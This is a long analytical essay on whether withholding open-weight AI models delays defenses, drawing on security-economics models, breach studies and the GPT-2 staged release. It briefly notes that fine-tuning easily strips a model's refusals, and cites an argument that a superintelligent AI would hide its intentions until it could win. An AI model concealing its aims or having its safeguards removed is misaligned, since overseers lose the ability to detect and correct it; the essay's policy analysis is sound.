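# The objection that defenses improve only after dangerous AI capabilities circulate

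## What the objection says and which decision it concerns

A large AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to users' input. The developer sets them by training the model on data. The strongest models are mostly closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through a hosted service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Some people who worry about misuse want developers to withhold the weights of very capable models until society has defenses against what attackers could do with them. One objection is that these defenses will not be developed in the meantime, because companies and governments prepare for attacks they can see. On this view, withholding a model delays defenses as well as attacks.

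*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, prefers "open-weight" to the broader term "open source" because developers who call a model open often withhold the training data and the full code. The weights are what matter for misuse, because anyone who has them can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new examples, and easily remove the refusals its developer built in. Users sometimes weaken those safeguards by accident while adapting a model for legitimate work. Licence terms help little. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used them for military purposes anyway. Once other people have copied the weights, nobody can recall them.

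Withholding a model means only that the developer does not publish its weights. The developer may still use the model internally, share it with selected partners or sell access through a hosted service, where staff can watch for abuse, close accounts and take the model down. The decision at issue is whether and when to also publish the weights, which cannot be undone.

A readiness condition is a rule that a model's weights stay unpublished until stated defenses are in place. For a model that is good at hacking, the rule might require repairing the flaws the model can find in widely used software. For a model that is good at biology, it might require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders. Özcan and colleagues recommend a similar policy, a tiered release in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safer. Models above a danger threshold would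 go only to credentialed researchers, or into sandboxes where people can work with a model without access to its weights, and some models might never be released. The same report urges governments to prepare for misuse, but mostly alongside the release decision. A readiness condition makes the release date depend on such preparations. This exposes it to the objection in a way that a test of the model alone is not, because a developer can make its own model safer but cannot make a hospital update its computers.

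### The premises and three strengths of the claim

Set out in steps, the objection is this:

1. Before attacks begin, the organisations that would have to pay for defenses have little incentive to do so.
2. Before attacks begin, defenders lack the data that would tell them which weaknesses matter and which countermeasures work.
3. Before attacks begin, there is no concrete threat around which a security team, a regulator or a legislature can organise its work.
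4. Withholding the weights postpones the attacks, and nothing else supplies the incentive, the data or the threat in their place.
5. Therefore defensive work starts only once the weights are out, and withholding them delays defense as much as offense.

If the argument is sound, a readiness condition is self-defeating, because nobody would build the required defenses while the model was withheld. The developer would end up either withholding the model forever or waiving the condition.

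The blogger Scott Alexander gives a political version of premises 1 and 3 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He proposes that the public hates preparing for threats but loves reacting, or overreacting, once they have struck, and his examples include the September 11 attacks and COVID. On this account, defenses improve because visible attacks create demand for them. But Alexander expects AI-assisted attacks to lead to a panicked ban on open weights. A public that reacts only to attacks may therefore not produce the better defenses that the objection requires.

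Premise 4 holds fully only if the withheld model is the only source of the capability, which it usually is not. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight model at hacking-related tasks performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. A single developer that withholds its weights therefore delays the downloadable version of a capability by roughly the time its rivals take to publish an equally capable model. Only a rule that bound every developer could delay it longer, and the objection is strongest against such a rule.

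The objection can also be a stronger or weaker claim. As an invented example, suppose attackers need one month after publication to put a model to use, and defenders need five months of work at full speed. If the developer publishes today and the defenders start today, society is exposed for four months.

- **Defenses improve only after circulation.** A six-month wait changes nothing, because both clocks start at publication and the exposure is still four months. This version, and no weaker one, yields the conclusion that withholding delays defense *as much as* offense.
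- **Defenses improve mostly after circulation.** Say defenders can do one of the five months' work in advance. Waiting then cuts the exposure to three months, and waiting longer cuts it no further. A readiness condition could still make sense if it listed only the part that defenders can do ahead.
- **Defenses improve faster after circulation.** Say defenders can do all of the work in advance, but at a third of the speed. A six-month wait gets two months' work done and leaves an exposure of two months; a twelve-month wait removes the exposure altogether. On this version the objection has turned into a complaint about how much waiting costs.

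The "only" version is the easiest to refute, because a single counterexample disproves it as a general claim. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) reports that two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws, which is a possible counterexample. One such programme does not show that defenders can prepare enough in advance, but it does shift the argument to the two weaker versions, which are claims about degree.

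### Five steps of circulation

"After circulation" is ambiguous too. A capability spreads by steps, and defensive work could begin at any of them.

| Step | What has happened | If defensive work starts here, what does withholding the weights do to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The developer has said that a model has the capability | Nothing |
| Demonstrated | Outsiders have seen evidence, for instance test results or the work of selected partners | Nothing |
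| Hosted for the public | Anyone can use the model through a service that the developer monitors | Nothing, provided the developer offers the service |
| Downloadable | The weights are public | Delays it |
| Used in attacks | Attackers have done harm with the capability | Delays it, so far as the attackers depend on these weights |

The order is typical and not fixed. Criminals can misuse a hosted model long before anyone can download it, for example.

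The objection's implications depend on how strong the claim is and which step it refers to. The claim that defenses improve only after a capability is announced is a strong claim about timing, but it doesn't undermine a readiness condition, because a developer can announce a capability and keep the weights. The claim that defenses improve only after the weights are downloadable would defeat a readiness condition, but it is much harder to believe, since it implies that defenders learn nothing useful from demonstrations or a hosted model. If defenses improve faster after public hosting, that is a reason to host the model. The claim that defenses improve mostly after attacks is perhaps the most plausible of these, but it is an uncomfortable defense of early release, because it implies that publication helps defenders through attacks that harm people.

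Many arguments for early release concern hosting. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) wants the best hacking-capable models widely available in closed form, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own more computing power, control the software under attack and can check it before it ships, while attackers will avoid services where dedicated teams watch them. These reasons all support public hosting. He also wants American laboratories to release more open weights, but his reason there is the risk of abandoning that market. His argument that defenders are already losing, and so have a strong motive to adopt AI quickly, counts against premise 1.

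Hugging Face, which runs a central repository for open models, defends openness more directly in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). It argues that open models give defenders the same class of capability that attackers can reach, and that without them only a few rich organisations would have it. Part of this argument does require downloadable weights. A bank or a hospital may be unwilling to send sensitive material to an outside provider, but with the weights it can run a model behind its own firewall and fine-tune it on its own data. However, the argument doesn't depend on an attack having happened first. A person could accept Hugging Face's claim that defenders lack tools and reject the objection's claim that they lack reasons and knowledge, or the reverse.

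### Who would publish and who would wait

Alexander reports that Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights in 2026. Supporters of openness do not all sound equally sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept his relaxed view after a wave of severe vulnerability disclosures that October, but admitted he was nervous.

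Others would delay release for a while and use the time to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the interval between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and proposes extending it modestly and using it for preparation. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for a similar reason. They define adaptation as whatever reduces the harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They allow that some adaptation happens spontaneously and some only in reaction to harm, but it can also be proactive, and they think it usually benefits from deliberate planning. They also argue that a society that has adapted can tolerate more open releases, which advocates of openness could welcome even if they oppose the initial delay.

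A stricter position holds that once misuse of open weights has appeared, it is too late to act. The operator of a hosted model can cut off the first abuser it detects, but the publisher of open weights cannot, and every later abuser already has the file. Özcan and colleagues therefore warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake.

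In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander argues for spending political effort on prevention only where, once the first shock came, it would be too late to respond. He thinks takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that test, since such a system would hide its intentions until it could win, but hacking does not, because its early damage would be visible and survivable. He puts bioterrorism with hacking because he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and governments would respond. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack may occur before a large one becomes possible. Demand-pull could therefore fail for biology, because the first warning could be a full-scale attack.

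### Resilience against nonproliferation

The fullest case against restricting access is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "nonproliferation" to mean any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build or distribute models, or a ban on open weights. They want policymakers to centre their strategy instead on resilience, which is a system's capacity to take a shock and keep its essential functions. The release of a dangerous open-weight model is one of the shocks they have in mind.

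They argue that the main defenses against misuse have to be downstream of the model. An attacker who uses AI for phishing may ask it to summarise public profiles and then to write a persuasive email. Neither task is malicious in itself, and the model cannot distinguish the attacker from a marketing department. Controls inside the model will therefore either block honest work or miss the attack. The defenses where a phishing attack arrives are email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and trained staff. For biological weapons, the equivalent is control over the purchase of materials.

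Nonproliferation would also be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. A regime that tried to contain a given capability would have to police smaller and smaller actors with increasingly harsh measures. It would also be brittle. If a few companies hold all the powerful models, one flaw in a model can affect every product built on it, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows when nearly everyone used it. A single leak of weights would defeat a strategy that relied on secrecy. Defenders also need capable models. Google, for example, added language models to the automated tools it uses to test open-source software for flaws. Nonproliferation also, they write, "directs attention away from" the sturdier downstream defenses.

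That last point comes closest to the objection because it also holds that restriction slows defense, but the mechanism is complacency rather than missing incentives and missing data. They assert this diversion of attention but document no case of it. They also come close to premise 2 when they agree with the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens that precaution and advance risk analysis suit AI badly, because a technology's risks are hard to establish before deployment. They would even welcome some demand-pull, in which the possibility of AI misuse makes governments hurry to fix old weaknesses such as poor pandemic prevention.

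However, they use the word "possibility" there, and they disagree with the objection on the central question. They describe resilience as "taking actions before harm occurs". They count early-warning systems, defenses against risks already identified, and incentives for software makers to adopt AI among the measures worth taking whatever AI turns out to be. They put open model releases in a separate group, to be pursued cautiously and with readiness to change course.

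Their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, differs more clearly from the objection. They list steps against biological attack that governments could take now, including better screening of DNA orders and exercises in which trusted experts try to defeat the safeguards. Evaluations before a model's release, they say, could give defenders more time to prepare if done well. They therefore accept that defenders can use a delay, which the objection denies. In their view, though, the delay will last a few months at most, and prolonging it would require sweeping state control over what people may publish. They also explain the lack of preparation differently, blaming veto points and procedure that make it easier for the federal government to restrict a handful of companies than to coordinate agencies, legislators and local operators. Attacks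 might push such a government to act, but so might ordinary administrative reform.

Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on the history of computer worms, in which the attacks came before the defenses, as demand-pull predicts. Defenders responded with bug bounties, automated testing and better patching, and nobody restricted access to computers. But the two grant that teenagers brought down major websites in the interim. They also grant that earlier government action on security could plausibly have reduced the damage, so in their account the defenses did not have to come after the attacks.

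So an advocate of withholding could adopt nearly all of their defensive programme and still want the extra months to carry it out. In their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available and call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. If they are right about the neglect, several years of circulating capabilities have not been enough to end it, which is also awkward for the objection.

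## Why organisations put off security spending until they see attacks

Economists who study computer security have built several models in which a well-run company, wanting only to keep its own costs down, leaves a weakness unfixed until somebody attacks it. These models are the best support for premise 1 of the objection, that organisations have little incentive to pay for defenses before attacks begin. But in most of them, an attack matters because of what the company learns from it, and a company can sometimes learn the same thing without being attacked.

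### What it is worth paying to stop an unseen threat

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a company should spend to protect a set of information such as a customer list. Their model has three inputs: the money the company would lose in a breach (λ), the probability that somebody attempts one (t), and the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company adds no protection (v). The expected loss is the product of the three. Spending an amount z lowers the probability of success from v to S(z, v), and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The net benefit of spending z is therefore

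(v − S(z, v)) × tλ − z

and the company should stop at the point where one more dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly a dollar. For two broad classes of the function S, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In most cases it is far lower. Mathematicians have since extended the result to a large array of such functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later restatement of the model.

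The ceiling on security spending rises in proportion to t, the chance of an attempted attack, which is why organisations spend so little on threats they haven't seen. Suppose a company would lose 10 million in a breach and its defenses would fail half the time. If its managers put the chance of an attempt at 1%, the expected loss is 50,000 and they should spend at most about 37% of that, or 18,500. If they then see two competitors suffer the same attack and raise their estimate to 20%, the expected loss becomes 1 million and the ceiling about 370,000, although the company's own systems haven't changed.

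However, t is only an estimate, and managers can revise it for other reasons. Maryland Smith Research (2026) notes that although the model is static, a company can keep using it by updating the probability of attack and the size of the loss as new information arrives. A convincing demonstration of what a withheld AI model can do would be such information.

Another of Gordon and Loeb's results complicates demand-pull. Under some plausible assumptions, a company should concentrate its spending on moderately vulnerable information and spend little or nothing on its most vulnerable information, which costs too much to protect. A capability that made some systems almost indefensible could therefore lead their owners to spend less on protecting them.

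The Gordon-Loeb model leaves out the attacker's choices by assuming that the probability of an attempted attack stays fixed whatever the company does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a strategic attacker, and the defender's optimal spending generally rises well above the Gordon-Loeb figure. Some of the apparent case for spending little therefore comes from this simplification.

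### Waiting as an option

In the Gordon-Loeb model, a company makes all its decisions at a single instant, so it cannot wait. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn added the possibility of waiting in 2003, using the idea of a real option, the right but not the obligation to invest later. The option to wait is worth more when the benefit of investing is more uncertain, and when the company could recover less of its money if the investment proved unnecessary.

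Gordon, Loeb and colleagues repeat that paper's hypothetical example in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). A company can hire security consultants for a year for $1 million, with no refund. The consultants will save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and after one month the company will know which. If it hires them at once, the expected saving is $1.44 million, for a net gain of $440,000. If it waits a month, it will hire them only in the high case, where the remaining eleven months bring a net gain of $1.2 million. The expected gain from waiting is half of that, or $600,000. This is $160,000 more than the gain from hiring at once, even though the company must still pay the full fee and goes without protection for a month.

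They then change one assumption by having the company join a group whose members report their breaches to each other. These reports let it predict with 85% accuracy which case it is in. Now it does best to hire the consultants immediately if the reports point to the high case, and the expected gain rises to $646,000. Acting on the reports beats waiting whenever their accuracy exceeds 72%. The information still comes from attacks, although on other companies, but an equally accurate forecast based on tests of an unreleased model would have the same effect. Premise 2 is about whether anyone could produce such a forecast.

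Suppose, as a simpler illustration, that protection against a new type of AI-assisted attack costs 1.0 million. There is a 0.2 probability that the attack type is real, in which case it would cost an unprotected company 4 million in total, including 0.5 million before the company could react. Investing now costs 1.0 million, while never investing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 4, or 0.8 million. Waiting to buy protection until after the first attack has the lowest expected cost, at 0.2 × (0.5 + 1.0), or 0.3 million.

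| Expected cost in millions | Invest now | Never invest | Wait for the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.2, first loss 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability 0.8, first loss 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Probability 0.2, first loss 10 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

In the middle row, a credible warning has raised the probability to 0.8, and investing now is the cheapest choice even though no attack has happened. In the bottom row, the probability is back at 0.2, but the first loss is 10 million (later losses stay at 3.5 million), and investing now is again the cheapest choice. In general, waiting is cheaper than investing now only if p(F + C) < C, where p is the probability that the threat is real, F is the loss before the company can react, and C is the cost of protection. If the first loss is 0.5 million, the company should wait unless it thinks the threat is at least two-thirds likely.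 If the probability is 0.2, it should wait unless the first loss would exceed 4 million.

F includes everything the company loses until its protection works, so it depends on how long protection takes to install as well as on the attack. F is small for a company that can install a filter in a day, but it may be very large for a hospital that must replace its computers. The hospital may therefore be wrong to wait, even if the threat is fairly unlikely.

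The example also suggests why companies may not seek warnings. Suppose a warning comes a fifth of the time and raises the probability to 0.8, while its absence lowers the probability to 0.05, so that the average is still 0.2. If the company invests when warned and otherwise waits, its expected cost falls from 300,000 to 260,000, so it would pay at most 40,000 for the warning. Yet the expected loss in the first attack falls from 100,000 to 20,000. If much of that loss would fall on customers, the warning is worth more to the public than to the company, which is a reason for a government or a model developer to supply it free.

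### Letting attackers find the weak point

So far we have assumed that the company knows which protection it would buy, but often it faces many possible attacks and cannot tell which one criminals will find cheapest. Böhme and Moore (2010) model this as an "iterated weakest link". In each round, the defender chooses which threats to block, and the attacker then uses the cheapest one left open, if it is profitable. The defender knows what each defense costs but has only a rough idea of what each attack costs. It therefore learns from an attack where the weakest link is and can fix it in the next round.

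For example, when British banks began to require a PIN for card payments in shops, they correctly expected fraud in shops and domestic fraud with stolen cards to fall. They did not foresee how quickly criminals would move to cash machines abroad and to purchases made without the card present. Losses from these purchases rose far above the forecast, and many banks then began to issue devices that checked PINs for online payments.

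Böhme and Moore also calculate the best strategy for defending a hypothetical $1 million asset against 25 threats, where a successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses, if there is only one chance to invest | Rounds with an attack | Defenses at the start, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
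| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

When uncertainty is moderate, a defender that can add protection later starts with nine defenses, instead of the twelve it would buy if it couldn't. It suffers more attacks but gets a better return on its security spending, 52.8% rather than 31.2%, because it wastes less on threats that never matter. This supports premise 1 more strongly than blaming short-sighted managers would, because a defender may know about a threat, have a defense available and still be right to wait.

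Böhme and Moore's model doesn't support the claim that defenses improve only after dangerous capabilities circulate. Even at the highest level of uncertainty, the defender buys three defenses before any attack. When uncertainty is high, the chance to react later increases early protection. A defender with a single chance to invest gives up because it cannot tell which threats to block, while one that can correct its mistakes finds it worthwhile to start. At moderate uncertainty, large set-up costs also lead the defender to invest more at the outset.

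The delay in this model comes from uncertainty, so anything that reduces uncertainty should shorten it. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security engineering, the work of finding and removing weaknesses before a system goes into use. This work costs money, but it makes attacks more expensive and teaches the defender some of what it would otherwise have learned about its vulnerabilities from attackers.

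### When other people bear the loss

A company can have all the information it needs and still spend too little on security, because part of the loss from an attack falls on other people. Economists call such losses externalities. If criminals steal a customer database, the customers suffer the fraud. Criminals who take over a company's computers may also use them to attack somebody else. Gordon and colleagues interviewed senior executives responsible for security spending and found that they gave externalities "little, if any" consideration.

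Customers and investors seem to penalise companies only mildly for data breaches. *Customer Responses and Economic Consequences of Data Breach Announcements* (Molitor) examined a breach in the hotel industry that exposed more than 380 million customer records. The company's revenue fell for about two months and then recovered. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) cites a review which found that, apart from a few catastrophic cases, listed companies lost only about 0.3% in stock market returns after a breach, and only briefly. It also cites a survey in which 11% of respondents had stopped dealing with a company after a breach.

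Attacks do not solve this problem. If the company in the illustration bears only a fifth of each loss, an attack type that costs society 4 million costs the company 0.8 million, which is less than the price of protection. The company will not invest now, and it still will not invest after the first attack, when it knows for certain that the threat is real.

Premise 1 combines two problems. Some companies hold back because they are unsure, and attacks can bring their spending forward. Others hold back because someone else would pay for the damage, and publishing a model's weights gives them no new reason to act unless the resulting attacks provoke lawsuits, public anger or regulation. Withholding the weights doesn't solve this second problem either. A readiness condition that depended on these companies would need legal duties or public money as well, or they would do little in the extra months.

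### What companies did after breaches

Bana and colleagues tested whether companies hire security staff after a data breach. They matched records of US breaches to a database of about 200 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2020. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compared the change in security hiring at 1,435 breached companies with the change over the same period at 87,628 companies that had not been breached. This separates the effect of a breach from a general rise in security hiring.

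In the six months after a breach became public, the probability that a company advertised a cybersecurity job in a given month rose by 2.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The rise was 1.3 points in the first quarter and 3.4 in the second. It was 3.6 points after hacks and card fraud, but there was no rise after the loss of paper files or portable devices, which makes it more likely that the breaches caused the hiring. The probability of advertising legal or public relations jobs also rose by 2.1 points, so some of the spending prompted by an attack goes to handling its legal and public relations consequences. Companies shifted their hiring towards security staff when a breach drew a sharp rise in news coverage and online searches.

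The paper describes the effect on security hiring as small. The full response may be larger, since job advertisements do not show work given to outside contractors. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies need attacks to make them build defenses. Two-thirds of the companies with no recorded breach advertised at least one job in the cybersecurity category during the decade. That category includes database administrators and systems analysts, so the advertisements do not prove good security, but they do show that companies pay for some of the relevant staff without having suffered a breach themselves.

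*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) examined 102 US organisations that had disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. In such attacks, criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. The study matched each organisation to one of similar size in the same industry that had not been attacked, and compared the security products both groups had in place in 2018 and 2022.

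An attack seems to make an organisation broaden its defenses. The victims and the matched organisations started with almost the same coverage. Out of five basic security functions, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them, the victims covered 1.54 on average in 2018 and 2.42 in 2022, while the matched organisations went from 1.51 to 1.93. In four core product categories, including firewalls and identity management, the victims' coverage rose from 1.31 to 1.91 while the others' fell from 1.41 to 1.37. Both differences are statistically significant.

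However, the total number of security products also rose at the organisations that were not attacked, from 2.46 to 5.11, compared with 2.43 to 6.51 among the victims. The extra increase among victims was not statistically significant. Part of the rise in both groups may be an artefact, because the database changed its classification and probably widened its coverage in the meantime. If the rest is real, the unattacked organisations could have prepared in advance, reacted to attacks on others, or responded, like the victims, to a new regulation or a sales campaign. The comparison cannot separate these explanations.

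That gap matters for the objection, because its premise concerns attacks anywhere, not only attacks on the company that pays. If one breach made a whole industry spend, demand-pull would be much stronger than the figures for victims suggest. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. *From Shares to Shields* finds that after an industry's first noticeable breach, other companies in the industry that had employee share ownership plans extended them, with 7 to 10% more employees owning shares. The author regards share ownership as a way to manage risk, but it does not measure security spending. Hajizada and colleagues cite a study of Finnish security managers who tended to choose the products that others had chosen. Such imitation could spread a reaction to attacks through an industry, but it could equally spread early preparation. They also cite case studies in which legal and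 contractual compliance often drove the spending, so attacks are not the only source of demand.

Case studies of large breaches give demand-pull some support. Gordon and colleagues examined Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, and concluded that companies raise their security spending immediately and significantly after a major breach. The retailer Target discovered its breach in December 2013 and announced in its annual report an investment of about $100 million in chip-enabled payment cards and card readers. But the company described this as accelerating "a previously planned investment", and its finance chief told the US Senate that it had spent hundreds of millions on security in the years before. This fits the claim that defenses improve *faster* after attacks, which is the weakest version of the objection.

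In *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson (2013) summarises research he did with Juhee Kwon on 2,386 US hospitals. Security investments that hospitals made before a breach were associated with lower rates of security failure than investments they made in reaction to one, and were also more cost-effective. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, the data came from an industry association's records for 2005 to 2009, and Kwon and Johnson used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how various factors change the rate at which breaches occur over time.

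The result supports preparing early, with two qualifications. Hospitals that invest early may be better managed in other ways, which would also reduce breaches. And "proactive" here means before a breach at that hospital, by which time many other hospitals had been breached. In terms of the illustration, p was already high, which makes investing now the cheaper choice anyway. The study therefore shows that reacting only to one's own losses is expensive, but it is weaker evidence on whether hospitals would prepare for a kind of attack that nobody had yet suffered.

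Some recent hiring may be a response to anticipated AI threats. The Star's *One job that is growing in the AI era* (2026) reports that cybersecurity job advertisements in the first quarter of 2026 were 11% above a year earlier, and attributes part of the demand to fear of AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) reports that demand across the G7 countries grew by 9.5% in the six months to March, after 6.8% in the previous six months. Both series end before developers announced stronger hacking models from April on, so those models cannot explain the growth. But ordinary attacks were already common, and faulty code written with AI was also creating security work, so the hiring is only weak evidence that organisations were preparing for AI threats.

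### Reacting as a deliberate strategy

If waiting saves money on average, a defender might adopt it as a policy. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) formally defends reactive security, the practice of spending on protection where an attack has shown the need for it. It models a computer system as a network of links, each of which is a step an attacker could take, such as moving from a web server to a customer database. In each round, the defender divides a fixed budget among the links, and money spent on a link raises the attacker's cost of using it. The attacker then chooses a route knowing how the budget was divided, and the defender sees which links the attacker used.

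The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the system at all. After each attack it shifts some of its budget towards the links just used, and gives more to those that are easier to defend. Barth and colleagues compare it with a proactive defender who knows the whole system in advance but must choose one division of the budget and keep it. They prove that the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds the profit against the best proactive one by at most

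B√(ln E / 2T) + B(ln E + k) / T

where B is the budget, E the number of links, T the number of attacks and k a constant that depends on how hard the links are to defend. Both terms shrink towards zero as attacks accumulate, so in the long run the reactive defender does almost as well as somebody who knew everything from the start.

A reactive defender can even do better than a proactive one who doesn't know which targets the attacker values. If ten targets look identical but only one is valuable to the attacker, a proactive defender has to spread the budget evenly, and the attacker's return is ten times what it would be against a defender who knew which target to protect. The reactive defender learns which target it is from the attacks. Barth and colleagues think security chiefs should question the assumption that proactive management is always superior. Rather than reacting only to the latest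 incident, they want companies to install monitoring tools, become able to deploy fixes quickly, and consider all past attacks, giving older ones less weight.

This is a serious argument for learning from attacks, but it doesn't address the question premise 1 raises. Barth and colleagues show that a defender can wait to decide *where* to spend its budget B, but they assume that it has the money, the staff and the means of detecting attacks before the first attack. A company that has none of these until somebody breaks in is not following their strategy. A readiness condition could require these general preparations and leave the choice of specific defenses until attacks showed where they were needed.

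The guarantee is also useful only after many attacks. In a system with 100 links and k equal to 1, the upper limit on the attacker's average excess profit is slightly more than the defender's entire budget after 10 attacks, about 21% of the budget after 100, and about 5% after 1,000. The defender may do better than these limits, but the early attacks matter most when a new capability appears.

Barth and colleagues state two further conditions. The budget must be liquid, meaning that the defender can move money and people between tasks without penalty, and no single attack can be catastrophic. They say reactive security is unsuited to catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round" in which the defender can use what it has learned. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophes and the protection of national and public assets, and in Böhme and Moore's example an attack costs only 2.5% of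 the asset's value. The theoretical case for waiting therefore comes from models in which the victim can absorb the losses.

Theft of card numbers usually meets those conditions, as does much ordinary cybercrime. AI-assisted hacking may meet them for each company but not for society as a whole. Suppose 1,000 companies would each lose 0.5 million before they could react. If attackers hit one company first and the other 999 install protection in time, the total first loss is 0.5 million. If attackers use a newly downloadable model against all of them in the same week, the total is 500 million, and no company has had a chance to learn from another. Waiting may still have been the right decision for each company based on its own figures.

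An attack on many companies at once would also strain the budget condition. The Star reports that some recruitment firms were already turning clients away in 2026, partly because there were too few qualified candidates. A company that reacts alone can hire experts from elsewhere, but a thousand companies reacting together would compete for the same people. In Bana and colleagues' data, the hiring response was strongest in the second quarter after a breach, but those data come from ordinary years in which only a small minority of companies were breached.

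Biological attacks fit the conditions worst, because the first could already be full-scale. The loss F would then be enormous, and there might be no second round in which better defenses could help. Society would lose less by preparing early, even if the probability of an attack were low. But the companies that could make vaccines or protective equipment in advance would bear almost none of the loss, so they have little reason to make them. Governments would have to create the demand themselves, for instance through subsidies or purchase commitments.

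## What defenders learn only from real capabilities and real attacks

According to premises 2 and 3 of the objection, defenders lack data and a concrete threat until attacks begin. "Data" here can mean three things. *Samples* are examples of what an AI model produces, such as fake news articles or malicious code, and engineers use them to train software that detects more of the same. *Traces* are step-by-step records of what an attacker did inside a system. *Evidence of use* shows which of the many known weaknesses attackers exploit. A developer can share samples from a model without releasing its weights, but it cannot know which weaknesses criminals would exploit if they had the model.

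### Samples, and the lesson of GPT-2

The argument that defenders need the model itself goes back at least to 2019. OpenAI worried that people would misuse its language model GPT-2 to produce deceptive text, so it published four versions over about nine months, from the smallest (124 million parameters) to the largest (1.5 billion), and watched for misuse between releases.

While OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that secrecy would leave people with little protection. They built Grover, a model with the same design as GPT-2 that writes a whole news article from a headline, a date and the name of a publication. Human raters found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover rewrote it, with the average score rising from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

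Zellers and colleagues then trained several detectors on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people. The best detector based on another model was right 73% of the time, while one based on Grover was right 92% of the time. They attributed the difference to Grover never picking the least likely words, a restriction that keeps its text coherent. Human writers occasionally use such words, and a detector based on Grover is best able to detect their absence. They concluded that releasing such generators is critical for defense.

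Another of their experiments bears more directly on premise 2. A detector trained on only a few articles from the largest Grover did no better than chance. Adding thousands of articles from a smaller, weaker Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%, achieving about two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. A detector trained only on Grover's articles also identified GPT-2's as machine-written with 96% accuracy.

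OpenAI's experience weakens the claim that the generator has to be public. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI published samples from the largest GPT-2 for outsiders to train detectors on, while withholding the model's weights. OpenAI's own detector worked better when based on RoBERTa, a model of a different design, than when based on GPT-2, contrary to what the Grover result would suggest. When OpenAI released the largest version in November 2019, the RoBERTa detector recognised about 95% of its text.

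OpenAI considered 95% accuracy too low for a detector to work alone. Suppose a website receives 10,000 comments, of which a machine wrote 100, and the detector is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds. It catches 95 of the 100, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 comments that people wrote, so more than four in five of its alarms are false. OpenAI also measured the 95% on text it had generated itself, which nobody had tried to disguise, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse that could have provided a harder test. Text from real adversaries would have made the test more informative, but publishing the weights earlier would not have produced many samples of it.

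In 2025 and 2026, getting samples is even less of an obstacle. Most of the strongest models are available through hosted services, so anyone building a detector can generate as much text as they need without the weights. Variety is a harder problem, because text now comes from many models, people can fine-tune the downloadable ones to write differently, and users can reword the output. OpenAI predicted in 2019 that detection would become harder as models grew, and more samples from any one model do little to prevent that.

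### Traces, and the breach at Hugging Face

The traces left by an attack show defenders how the intruder got in, what it took and which alarms it avoided. Without them, security staff have to guess and may protect the wrong part of the network.

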